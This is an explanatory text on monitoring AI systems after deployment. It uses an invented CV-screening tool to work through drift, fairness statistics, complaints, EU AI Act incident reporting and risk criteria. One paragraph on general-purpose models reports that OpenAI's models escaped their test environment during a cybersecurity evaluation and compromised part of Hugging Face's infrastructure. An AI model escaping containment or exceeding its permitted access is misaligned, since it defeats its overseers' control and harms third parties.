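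Either kind of drift may or may not harm people. If the firm opens a depot in another city, applicants' addresses will change, but a tool that ignores addresses will work as before. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that changes in the type of imaging machine doubled the rate at which the AI recalled women for further tests. The data used to tune that system were eight years older than the data in the prospective test.

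Falling performance means the product makes more mistakes, and measuring it requires some record of the right answers. The average can hide a widening gap between groups. Suppose the tool misjudges 10% of 1,600 younger applicants and 10% of 400 older ones, for a total of 160 + 40 = 200 mistakes. A year later, it misjudges 8% of the younger group and 18% of the older one, for a total of 128 + 72 = 200 mistakes. Overall accuracy is still 90%, but the error rate for older applicants has almost doubled.

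A product can also pass a check on selection rates but fail a check on qualified applicants. Suppose 40% of each group are above the line, so the ratio of selection rates is 1.0, but half of the 400 older applicants are qualified. Only 160 older applicants are above the line, so at least 40 of the 200 qualified ones miss out. If 40% of the younger applicants are qualified, every qualified younger applicant could get through.

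Overall results can hide gaps between men and women in particular jobs or age groups. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited seven stages of a Barcelona public employment agency's hiring process, including the software, the staff's own judgement and the employers' decisions. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for mid-salary jobs, women's shortlisting rate was only 0.786 times the comparison rate, and the ratio for women aged 46 to 55 was 0.77. For the invented tool, this is a reason to measure the recruiters' final shortlist as well as the scores, because a gap can arise at either point.

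Accuracy measurements can fail to reveal drift. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems* cites a 2024 study by Kore and colleagues in which overall accuracy did not reveal a large data shift caused by COVID-19, but a dedicated drift detector did. A team therefore needs several indicators, and should check for harm when one of them signals a change in the input data.

### How large a gap has to be

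Suppose the provider of the invented tool combines the figures from six employers, each the size of the logistics firm. Together they receive 2,000 applications a month, 1,600 from people under 50 and 400 from people aged 50 or over. The tool places 40% of the younger group and 34% of the older group above the line. The ratio of the older group's rate to the younger group's is 34/40, or 0.85. Some months later the older group's rate has fallen to 30%, and the ratio to 0.75.

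Under the US standard described in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a group suffers adverse impact if its selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The table's threshold for unfairness follows this standard.

The test for chance compares the gap between the two selection rates with its standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies through luck alone. The standard error here is the square root of 0.40 × 0.60 / 1,600 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 400, or about 2.6 percentage points, so the ten-point gap is about 3.8 standard errors. If the tool treated both groups alike, luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand months.

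Only 50 applicants a month are over 60. Between them and the younger applicants, the same ten-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors wide, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in about one month in eight. The logistics firm has a similar problem if it looks only at its own applicants. It has about 267 younger and 67 older ones a month, which makes the gap about 1.6 standard errors wide. Bommasani and colleagues use a slightly different formula, which pools the two selection rates, but it leads to the same conclusions here.

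The provider can be confident that older applicants do worse than younger ones, but much less confident that anything about the tool changed between the two measurements. The drop from 34% to 30% in the older group is only 16 people, or about 1.2 standard errors. The measured ratio is 0.75, but the true ratio could still be 0.8 or higher, since anything from about 0.64 to 0.88 would fit the data.

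The earlier ratio of 0.85 did not prove equal treatment either. The six-point gap was already about 2.3 standard errors wide. At the younger group's rate, another 24 older applicants a month would have been above the line. The 0.8 threshold determines when somebody must investigate a gap, but whether the gap is tolerable is a separate judgement.

### False alarms and the cost of avoiding them

The provider will want to check more than one gap. Checking four indicators for five group comparisons at each of six employers makes 120 checks a month. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the provider can expect an average of six false alarms in a month when nothing has changed. If the checks were independent, the chance of a month with no false alarms would be about 0.2%. In practice, the checks share applicants, so false alarms will tend to occur together, but the average is still six.

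After a few months of this, staff will probably stop taking alarms seriously. The simplest remedy is a stricter limit, set by dividing the 5% by 120, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month at or below 5%. A gap must then be about 3.5 standard errors to raise an alarm. The ten-point gap would still raise one, but a real gap of eight points, which would keep 32 older applicants a month from placing above the line, would usually go unnoticed in any single month.

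Another remedy is to pool several months of data, which makes the groups larger and the figures steadier. For the 50 applicants over 60, a constant ten-point gap would take about six months to reach the stricter limit. By then, the gap would have kept about 30 people below the line.

Pooling data across employers gives faster results but can hide discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. All the applicants had played online assessment games run by one company, pymetrics, whose models then recommended some applicants and not others. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is well above the threshold.

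Within individual positions, however, the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions that the team could test, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, they would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. Before the team corrected for the number of tests, the share was 17.6%. The correction limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged positions, so it is less strict than dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests.

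These results come from real decisions, on a scale few hiring studies have matched. They do not prove that the gaps were illegal, because Bommasani and colleagues could not see how good the applicants were or whether a fairer model was available. But they are a strong reason to keep separate figures for each position. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) recommends publishing two averages, one that gives large employers more weight and one that treats all employers equally. In either average, a gap against older applicants at one employer can still cancel out a gap in their favour at another.

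A sequential chart keeps a running total, so several slightly bad months can add up to an alarm. In the version called CUSUM (cumulative sum), the invented tool's provider subtracts eight points from each month's measured gap and adds the result to the total, which resets to zero if it would be negative. Eight is the midpoint between the usual gap of six points and the gap of ten that the provider wants to detect. With an alarm limit of five, monthly gaps of 5, 9, 10 and 11 points give totals of 0, 1, 3 and 6, which sets off the alarm in the fourth month.

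With groups of 1,600 and 400, such a chart gives a false alarm about once in seven years on average. It takes about three months to notice that the gap has grown to ten points. If the provider ran 120 similar charts, it would still get one or two false alarms a month. Raising the limit to ten would reduce this to about one a year across all the charts, but lengthen the average delay to nearly six months. About 16 older applicants lose a place above the line for each month of delay.

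*KAISEN* (2026) applies CUSUM to differences between groups of patients and reports both the false-alarm rate and the detection delay. Its method is an early experiment and not ready for clinics. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) develops sequential tests for reports from affected people and finds that correcting for many groups at once adds only a modest delay, which is encouraging for a provider with 120 charts.

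Reviewers can find out why an alarm occurred, which a chart can't show. If there are six alarms a month and each leads somebody to reread 60 CVs at five minutes per CV, the work takes 30 hours. The reviewers should not see the tool's scores, or they may agree with them, as the second recruiter did with the first. It probably makes sense to use the charts to select the cases people examine, and to add a small random sample for problems that no chart covers.

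### Where practitioners get stuck

NIST published a broader survey of these difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drafted a set of monitoring categories from an initial 23 papers. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop remarks by category and by the problem they described, and the team sorted extracts from the papers in the same way.

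The six categories ask whether a system:

- still works as intended (functionality);
- provides consistent service (operations);
- is transparent and of high quality for the people who use it (human factors);
- withstands attack and misuse (security);
- follows laws and rules (compliance);
- promotes human flourishing (large-scale impacts).

Ethical risks have no category of their own, and a gap between age groups could fall under functionality, compliance or large-scale impact. A company that assigns each category to a different team should therefore decide who looks for such gaps.

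Workshop participants wanted clearer ways to set a performance baseline and to decide how far a system may depart from it before somebody acts. They lacked reliable records of correct answers and had trouble detecting drift. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues suggest could mean that researchers have neglected them. Practitioners know too little about who uses a system and how it changes people's behaviour. One participant said that pop-up surveys don't help much because people ignore them or only the unhappy ones respond.

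The gaps in measuring large-scale impacts are more basic. Participants asked how to define impact at all, and how to tell whether harmful events affect some groups disproportionately.

The survey shows which problems experienced people recognise. It does not test solutions or measure how often monitoring fails, and it focuses mainly on generative AI. Still, several of the gaps it identifies would be just as much of a problem for the provider of a simple scoring tool.

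### Characteristics that nobody has recorded

Comparing age groups was easy because applicants had given their ages. Employers in the EU often have no data on applicants' ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, because data protection law forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. He and colleagues consider explicit consent the only exception likely to fit monitoring after release, but an applicant can hardly refuse freely when the request comes from a possible employer.

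The new Article 4a of the AI Act may not solve this. He et al., writing when the article was still a proposal, read its exception as covering data used for training, validation and testing, but not for monitoring a product's outputs. If that reading holds for the final text, the logistics firm would need another legal basis for using ethnicity data to check its shortlists.

One proposed way to measure selection rates by ethnic group uses an independent third party, such as a research centre. Applicants are asked for their ethnic group after they learn the result of their application, and each answer is split into two numbers. If the code for an applicant's ethnic group is 3 and the random number is 58, the employer receives 61 and the third party receives −58. Neither number alone reveals the answer. A joint calculation uses both to work out each group's selection rate without showing either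 party an individual's answer. Applicants who decline get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who took part.

He and colleagues tried the calculation at InfoJobs, a large job platform in Spain. They processed 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates to 8,429 job offers, covering January to June 2024, in about 46 minutes. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. A dashboard showed the results for each job offer, job title and company, and for the whole platform.

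The InfoJobs results show that the calculation is fast enough for regular use. Whether applicants would trust the arrangement is still unknown, because InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates had already supplied. He and colleagues report on feasibility and do not say how fair the platform's hiring was. The system could not send automatic alerts from the start because they found it too hard to agree on legally sound thresholds. EU discrimination law has no fixed numerical limit like the 0.8 used in the United States, and courts look at the circumstances of each case.

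Voluntary disclosure can also distort measured selection rates if successful applicants are more willing to state their ethnicity than unsuccessful ones. Suppose 400 of the invented tool's applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 120 of them are selected. If 60% of those selected and 30% of those rejected disclose their ethnicity, the provider sees 72 successes and 84 rejections, a selection rate of 46%. The true rate is 30%. If selected and rejected applicants in the majority are equally willing to answer, the provider measures the majority's rate correctly, at 40%. The minority then seems to do better than the majority, although its true selection rate is 10 percentage points lower.

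Asking only after the result makes consent freer but could well make this distortion worse. Statisticians can correct for missing answers only by assuming something about why people did not respond, and they cannot confirm that assumption from the answers they have.

Missing data can also exclude whole positions from the analysis. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the comparison involving Black applicants. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact.

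### Outcomes that come late or never

The logistics firm learns whether somebody is good at the job only after they have worked there for months, and it never learns this about the people it rejects. If the tool starts misjudging people in January, the firm may not find out until summer.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes two kinds of test for hospitals that compare data from before and after release. One checks for a change in the patients' characteristics and can start immediately. The other checks for a fall in performance and requires outcomes, which may be late, costly or unavailable. In the meantime, *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring substitutes, such as the spread of the model's predictions and its confidence, and regularly testing the model on fresh data. If the invented tool's average score dropped from 60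 to 52 in the week after a supplier changed its model, the provider would have good reason to investigate without waiting for outcomes.

Substitutes can't show what would have happened to rejected applicants. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses a similar problem, in which radiologists no longer look at images the AI has classified as normal. It suggests that they still report on a random sample of those images.

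The logistics firm could do the same by interviewing ten randomly chosen applicants from below the line each month, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. Suppose that after a year it would gladly hire three of the 120 it interviewed. If about 2,500 applicants a year fall below the line, the best estimate is that the tool screens out about 60 such people a year, but any number from about 20 to 180 would be consistent with the result. This estimate is rough and requires paying for 120 extra interviews, but it is far better than the firm could get from its employees' records alone.

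### When monitoring itself does harm

Monitoring can intrude on recruiters as well as on the applicants whose CVs the firm keeps. To measure reliance through response times, the employer has to record how long each recruiter spends on each CV. A manager could use the same record to discipline slow readers, which would give recruiters a reason to hurry and make the reliance worse.

Rao and colleagues list privacy among the barriers to monitoring. They cite research on AI agents in which timestamps and activity details could help a third party identify users, so removing names is not always enough to protect privacy.

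Calculating totals in secret protects the inputs, but the published results can still reveal someone's personal data. Suppose a dashboard updates the total number of applicants from each religious group daily, and one person from a small group applies on Tuesday. Anyone who knows who applied that day can work out that person's religion by comparing Monday's total with Tuesday's. A minimum group size does not prevent this if the group grows from 30 to 31 and both totals are published. Publishing the totals monthly makes this harder but also delays any alarms based on them.

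Another protection is to add random noise to the totals. If the noise typically shifts a count by about three, 120 successes among 400 applicants might be reported as 117 or 123, and the selection rate barely changes from 30%. With 15 successes among 50 applicants, the same noise could move the rate from 30% to 24% or 36%. The noise therefore distorts the figures for the smallest groups most, and those figures are already the least certain.

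The employer can limit the harm by collecting data for one purpose, restricting access and setting a deletion date. It should also drop any indicator that nobody has acted on in a year, unless the indicator guards against a rare but serious harm. The monitoring data should have their own entry in the risk register.

### Wrongs without a good indicator

CDAO asks teams whether a risk involves anything that will be hard to measure, and the loss of dignity is a good example. Suppose an applicant spends a Sunday on her application and receives a rejection four seconds after sending it. She may feel that the firm treated her as a file to sort. Her complaint would make sense even if the tool scored her accurately and treated every group alike.

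The firm could measure the concern by proxy, for example by counting the applicants it rejects without anyone opening their CVs, or by recording the time between an application and the reply. This is partly a practical measure, because a concern without an indicator never sets off a trigger. Some proxies are also close to the wrong itself. A large part of the applicant's objection is that nobody read her CV, so if the share of unread CVs rises from 20% to 70%, the firm ought to discuss the change.

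Participants at the NIST workshops raised two problems with measuring these risks. The first is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being informative once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers want longer reply times, for example, the firm can hold back each rejection for three days. The second is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. A team with precise figures on reply times may spend its meetings on those and never ask whether applicants should have to play games or record videos for a machine at all.

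Another objection to using a rate is moral. People may be tempted to treat a wrong as small because it is rare, and the applicant is complaining precisely about being treated as a number.

These objections are strong reasons not to treat a proxy as proof that all is well, but a firm can still require someone to investigate when the figure is bad. The logistics firm could start a review when unread CVs rise, but never close the concern because the figure is low. Once a year, someone outside the recruitment team could also interview 20 rejected applicants about how they were treated. Twenty interviews would be too few to give a reliable percentage, but they might reveal a wrong that nobody had thought to measure.

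## Complaints, appeals and incident reports

Some people report problems with a product without being asked. An applicant sends an angry email, a recruiter mentions an odd score, or a charity publishes a test. These reports often concern something the team never thought to measure. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training chapter on data protection, expects organisations to learn of some risks only after an AI system has harmed somebody. It advises them to track even harms that look like freak events, because the same circumstances can recur. Logs help to reconstruct what the system did, but somebody has to talk to the people who operate the system and the people it affects to see the harm itself.

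### Five kinds of report

| Report | Meaning | In the invented CV-screening tool | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | A user's remark about how the product works, with no claim that it wronged anyone | A recruiter says that the work summaries leave out part-time jobs | Confusion and workarounds that leave no trace in the logs |
| Complaint | An objection from anyone who expects a reply | An applicant objects to a rejection that came four seconds after she applied | Wrongs for which the team has no indicator |
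| Appeal | A request to reconsider one particular decision | An applicant asks for a person to read his CV | Whether the decision about a rejected person was right |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A recruiter notices that the tool has mixed up two applicants, just before the rejections go out | Controls that worked only by luck |
| Incident | An event in which the product contributed to harm | Qualified applicants lose interviews because the tool misread their CVs | How a fault turns into harm, and for whom |

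People rarely say whether their message is an appeal or a complaint, so it is safer to log an unclear one as both. A rejected applicant who writes "this can't be right" may want a second look, an explanation, or for the firm to stop using the software. If the firm treats her message only as an appeal, a recruiter rereads her CV and offers an interview, but nobody fixes the fault in the tool. If it treats the message only as a complaint about the software, the provider may repair the tool six weeks later, after someone else has been given the job.

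Appeals give the firm a second judgement about people it turned down, which its records on employees can't provide. But the people who appeal are not a representative sample, since applicants with strong CVs are probably the most likely to appeal. If recruiters uphold 12 of 20 appeals, that doesn't mean 60% of all rejections are wrong.

A team can learn from near misses before anyone is harmed. But near misses can easily go unrecorded, because the person who resolves one, such as a recruiter who has just sorted out a mix-up, has little reason to write it down.

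Official terms for incidents differ. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an "AI incident" as involving actual harm and an "AI hazard" as involving potential harm, so a near miss is a hazard. The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident".

### One complaint from start to finish

In the invented example, a forklift driver applies to the logistics firm and is rejected. A former colleague who did the same job at the same warehouse for the same six years gets an interview. The driver emails the firm to ask why. She does not mention AI because she does not know the firm uses it.

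The recruiter who opens the applicant's email logs her complaint that day in her own words. He does not ask her to show that software was at fault. He also stops the automatic deletion of her CV, her score and the work history the tool extracted. The firm normally deletes these after six months, so a late investigation would otherwise have nothing to examine.

The next step is triage, which means deciding how urgent a report is and who should handle it. The vacancy closes in four days, so the appeal can't wait for a technical investigation. The recruitment manager gives the CV to a recruiter who has not seen the score, and sends the question about the tool to the provider and to the owner of the risk.

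The second recruiter finds that the driver meets every requirement. The provider finds that the tool missed the last job on her CV because the dates are in a separate box. To confirm the cause, the provider copies the same text into a plain layout and scores it again. The score rises from 38 to 71, above the cut-off of 55.

The driver gets her interview before the vacancy closes. The firm explains what went wrong and corrects her record so the old score does not count against her next time. If the job had already gone to someone else, an interview for the next similar vacancy would be a partial remedy at best.

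Other people have presumably missed interviews because of the same fault. The layout fault is rare enough that a test of 1,000 CVs can easily miss it, but across fifty employers it affects about 200 CVs a year. The provider sends all fifty employers a search that detects the layout. They too delete rejected CVs after six months, so they find only about 100. After correction, 60 of those applicants score above the cut-off, and the employers write to offer each of them a fresh reading.

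Three of the 60, including the forklift driver, had complained. Each had written to a different employer, and the other two employers had treated the complaint as a one-off. Deletion protected the privacy of the remaining hundred or so applicants, but also made it impossible to put things right for them.

### Why few complaints can hide a lot of harm

The driver complained because she happened to know somebody with the same work history. Most applicants see only their own rejection, which looks the same whether or not the process was fair. The European Commission says the AI Act is needed partly because it is difficult to tell whether a hiring decision unfairly disadvantaged someone.

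Applicants may also not know that software played a part in the decision. From December 2027, Article 26(11) of the Act will require employers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. This should help, though applicants may miss the information if it is only a line in a privacy notice.

Even an applicant who is suspicious of the tool may have nothing to gain by complaining. Someone who has found another job would only lose an hour, and someone who hopes to apply again may not want a reputation as a troublemaker. Users also have reasons not to report problems. For example, a recruiter who reports a near miss may reveal her own carelessness. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical emergency department whose doctors find an AI tool useless and ignore it. Nobody there has a reason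 to report a malfunction, so neither the manufacturer nor the regulator hears of the problem.

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a tool does little harm, because most of the people it wrongs may never complain. Suppose that one wronged applicant in five suspects a mistake, half of those find out where to complain, and half of those decide to do so. Then 5% complain, or three people out of 60. At the logistics firm, 20 applicants a year originally lost interviews because of gaps in their CVs. At the same rate, they would send an average of one complaint a year, and the chance of a year with no complaints would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

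The manager's inference works much better for harm that people notice at once and can trace to its source. If the tool sent 300 applicants to the wrong address for their interviews, applicants would start calling that morning, so a lack of calls would be good evidence that this had not happened. A lack of complaints is very weak evidence that the tool has not scored applicants too low.

A rise in complaints is hard to interpret too. If the firm adds a complaints link to every rejection email, the number may triple even though the tool hasn't changed. That would be an improvement, but a manager with a target for reducing complaints would have a reason to remove the link. The firm could also offer in each rejection email to have a person reread the application, without asking the applicant for a reason. It could accept reports from unions and job centres, which see many applicants and can make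 comparisons that a single applicant cannot.

### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Providers of high-risk systems will have to report some incidents to the authorities. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- somebody's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
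- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The breach of duties is the part that matters most for a hiring tool. It doesn't include the word "serious", so on a literal reading a single unlawful rejection might count. But under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers would report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. Its examples of reportable breaches include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

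The draft's test for causation is broader. Harm counts if it would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction, even if a person made the final decision. The provider of hiring software is therefore not excused from reporting harm because an employer made the final choice, if the employer considered only the candidates the software let through.

The layout fault in the invented tool is probably not a serious incident, because the layout of a CV is not a protected characteristic. But if a job centre that serves mainly one ethnic minority handed out the template, most of the 60 applicants would belong to that minority, and the fault could amount to indirect discrimination. The draft sets no number for "a large scale", so the provider would have to judge whether 60 people are enough. It would also have to know about all 60, and each employer sees only one or two of them. The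 narrow reading means authorities receive far fewer minor reports, but it makes the search for other affected people much more important.

European Commission's *Article 73* page has the current text on deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Each deadline runs from the day when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

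- 15 days in most cases;
- 10 days if somebody has died;
- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

An unlawful practice can count as a widespread infringement if it harms people's collective interests and the same operator commits it in at least three member states at once. If the hypothetical provider has customers in three member states, it might have two days rather than fifteen to report a discriminatory fault. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

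Under the draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. A logistics firm that reads its complaints once a week could struggle to act this quickly.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations, so repairing a harmful fault may have to wait until the authorities have been informed. The provider in the invented example could keep a copy of the faulty version with its logs, inform the authority and ask recruiters to read the affected CVs themselves in the meantime. The authority has seven days to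 take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on all this by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, with a reporting template, and took comments until 7 November. Some of the draft's lists are unfinished, including the one defining when a provider counts as unreachable. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that Latvia's central bank (Latvijas Banka) updated after the July 2026 amendments, still lists the guidance as a draft. The reporting duty starts at the same time as the other duties for high-risk systems, which is 2 December 2027 for providers of recruitment tools.

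Under separate rules, providers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

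### The OECD's common framework

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) gives governments 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that they can compare cases across countries and sectors and spot emerging risks. Each country can adapt its response to its own laws. The framework mainly helps governments learn from each other's cases, whereas the AI Act requires providers to report to an authority that can act against them.

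The OECD's definitions also cover more. An incident can be a series of events and can involve several AI systems, and the possible harms include breaches of labour rights and harm to communities. Sixty rejections at different employers could therefore count as one incident, even if no employer thought its own rejections worth reporting. For a *serious* incident, the OECD requires a serious breach of duties that protect rights. The Commission's narrow reading brings the AI Act closer to this requirement, and the Commission says it wants to align the two where possible.

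A provider could use the OECD's definitions, including the one for hazards, in its internal log and mark the entries that meet the Act's test. One log may not satisfy every country, however. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews the proposals for such systems and finds that their design choices and policy goals differ and sometimes conflict.

Article 73 relies mainly on providers to report their own products' failures. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favours combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Citizen reports seem especially useful for revealing unfair treatment, which a provider may not notice or may prefer not to find.

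### What reports on AI medical devices miss

Medicine has far more experience with compulsory reporting. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and about malfunctions that would probably cause either if they recurred. Babic and colleagues examined reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and linked 943 of them to a set of 823 devices. Manufacturers had classed 857 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both death cases, the family had either told the manufacturer that the death was unrelated to the device or given no sign that the device was involved.

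Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. This does not show that they are dangerous, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and Babic and colleagues point out that these manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Many of the glucose monitor's reports resulted from user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. A system for monitoring patients remotely would rank much lower by number of reports because it had only two, but both were reports of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

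None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. These gaps matter more for AI because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

Forms about individual patients would miss some faults even if they were filled in better. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The device is clearly wrong about the group, but no single result proves a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. A form about one patient also can't show a higher error rate for one ethnic group, or changes in the kinds of patients a hospital treats. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every three months on performance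 and on changes in training data and conditions of use.

Under Article 73(10) of the EU's AI Act, manufacturers of AI medical devices will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate legislation on medical devices covers injuries. A device that works worse for one ethnic group could breach those rights, but the manufacturer would need statistics on groups of patients to know that it had anything to report.

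### Findings from outside testers

A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline from a chatbot has no reason to complain until it is too late, but a tester who knows the deadline can catch the mistake beforehand. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots often gave biased or inaccurate answers with misleading confidence, which gives voters even less reason to doubt them.

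When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources as failures, 90% of the election answers failed. More than half of the failures therefore involved no factual error. To act on such a finding, a company needs the failed answers and the grading rules as well as the percentage. After a fix, someone should repeat the test with some new questions added, in case the fix works only on the old ones.

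States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving, but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions from voters. An answer that gives the right polling place but leaves out the need for identification could still prevent somebody from voting. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that works against extremism, also examined gaps between answers in different languages, which a voter who asks in only one language could not notice.

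Outsiders could test the invented CV tool by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in layout. No CV has an official correct score, but two CVs with the same content should get the same score. Fake applications would waste recruiters' time, so the provider could give testers a separate account. The account would have to run the same version and settings that employers use, or the results may not hold for real applicants.

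## Deciding whether a risk is still acceptable, and when to stop

The logistics firm in the invented example can learn from monitoring that 36 qualified applicants a year lose interviews because of gaps in their CVs. Somebody still has to decide whether the firm may keep using the tool at that level of harm.

### Risk appetite and acceptability criteria

Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take to achieve its aims. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* describes five levels for each category of risk, from "averse" to "eager", and recommends that a department's board ideally approve the choice. It describes defining the appetite as the most challenging part of any such toolkit.

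A risk appetite is too general to decide a particular case. If the logistics firm's board is "cautious" about unfairness, the risk owner still doesn't know whether 36 lost interviews are too many. To decide, the owner needs an acceptability criterion, a rule, set in advance, for whether a residual risk can be accepted. The invented firm's criterion was a limit of 30 people a year.

That limit applies to the residual risk from one hazard. The overall residual risk, from all the hazards together, can be unacceptable even if each hazard meets its own criterion. Suppose a woman returning to work has a gap in her CV, a lapsed forklift certificate and an unusual CV layout. If each has a 5% chance of losing her an interview, and the chances are independent, her overall chance of losing it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Each hazard would still meet a limit of 6%. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk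 management has separate processes for setting the criteria for individual and overall residual risk.

The firm probably also needs criteria that limit both the number of people affected and the rate. The returners' programme tripled the number of people who lost interviews, but it also tripled the number of applicants with gaps, so the rate stayed at 5%. A limit on the rate alone would not have revealed the increase. If the firm limited only the number, it could meet the limit by closing the returners' programme, which would leave the same people worse off.

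### Why the criterion has to come first

An owner who wanted to keep the tool after a count of 36 could correctly point out that this is less than 1% of all 4,000 applicants, or that the rate among applicants with gaps had fallen from 5% to 3%. If the firm had not set a limit beforehand, it would probably have adopted one of these figures as the limit, because people who have paid for a tool tend to prefer the figure that lets them keep it.

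The 3% argument has some merit, though. An applicant with a gap is safer than at release, so the firm might sensibly add a rate to its criterion. Other good reasons to revise a criterion include a change in the law, new evidence about how badly a lost interview affects people, and a better method that makes a lower limit achievable. CEN-CENELEC's draft provides for updating criteria as well as establishing them.

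A fair test is whether the firm would make the same change if the latest count had been favourable. The owner should judge the current result by the old criterion and act on it. Someone who gains nothing from keeping the tool in use can then approve a new criterion for the next review, with the reason in writing. Raising a trigger, as the owner did when the returners' programme opened, needs less care because it doesn't change the limit.

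### What a risk score can hide

The British toolkit multiplies scores for likelihood and impact to give a risk score, which looks like a ready-made criterion for acceptability. Likelihood scores 1 below 5%, 2 from 5% to 20%, 3 from 20% to 50%, 4 from 50% to 80% and 5 above that. Impact scores range from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

A 19% chance of a catastrophic impact therefore scores 2 × 5 = 10, while a 21% chance of a major impact scores 3 × 4 = 12. The catastrophic risk ranks lower because its likelihood is two percentage points lower, but few teams can estimate the chance of a new failure that precisely. A 49% chance of a major impact would also score 12.

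Multiplying the scores also treats them as quantities, although they are only ranks. On the toolkit's financial scale, a loss of £200,000 to £1 million has an impact of 4, and anything larger has an impact of 5. If the catastrophe would cost £2 million and the major loss £500,000, their expected losses are £380,000 and £105,000. The catastrophe's expected loss is more than three times as large, even though its score is lower.

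The likelihood score stops being informative for harms that happen regularly. With 20 lost interviews a year, at least one is almost certain, so the likelihood is 5, and it is still 5 with 60. The increase would affect the overall score only if the team raised the impact, and the toolkit's measures of impact may not prompt it to do so. On one measure, a rise of more than 8% in complaints counts as catastrophic. A firm that gets 25 complaints a year would reach that level with three more, but 60 wronged applicants who never complain would not change the figure. The toolkit also has a verbal scale for fairness, from "no change" to "severe negative impact", which the team has to apply using its own judgement.

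Averaging can also hide severe harm to a small group. When a risk has several possible outcomes, the toolkit lets teams either take a weighted average of their impacts or use the highest. If 95% of applicants would suffer a negligible impact (scored 1) and 5% a catastrophic one (scored 5), the average weighted by share of applicants is 1.2, while the highest impact is 5.

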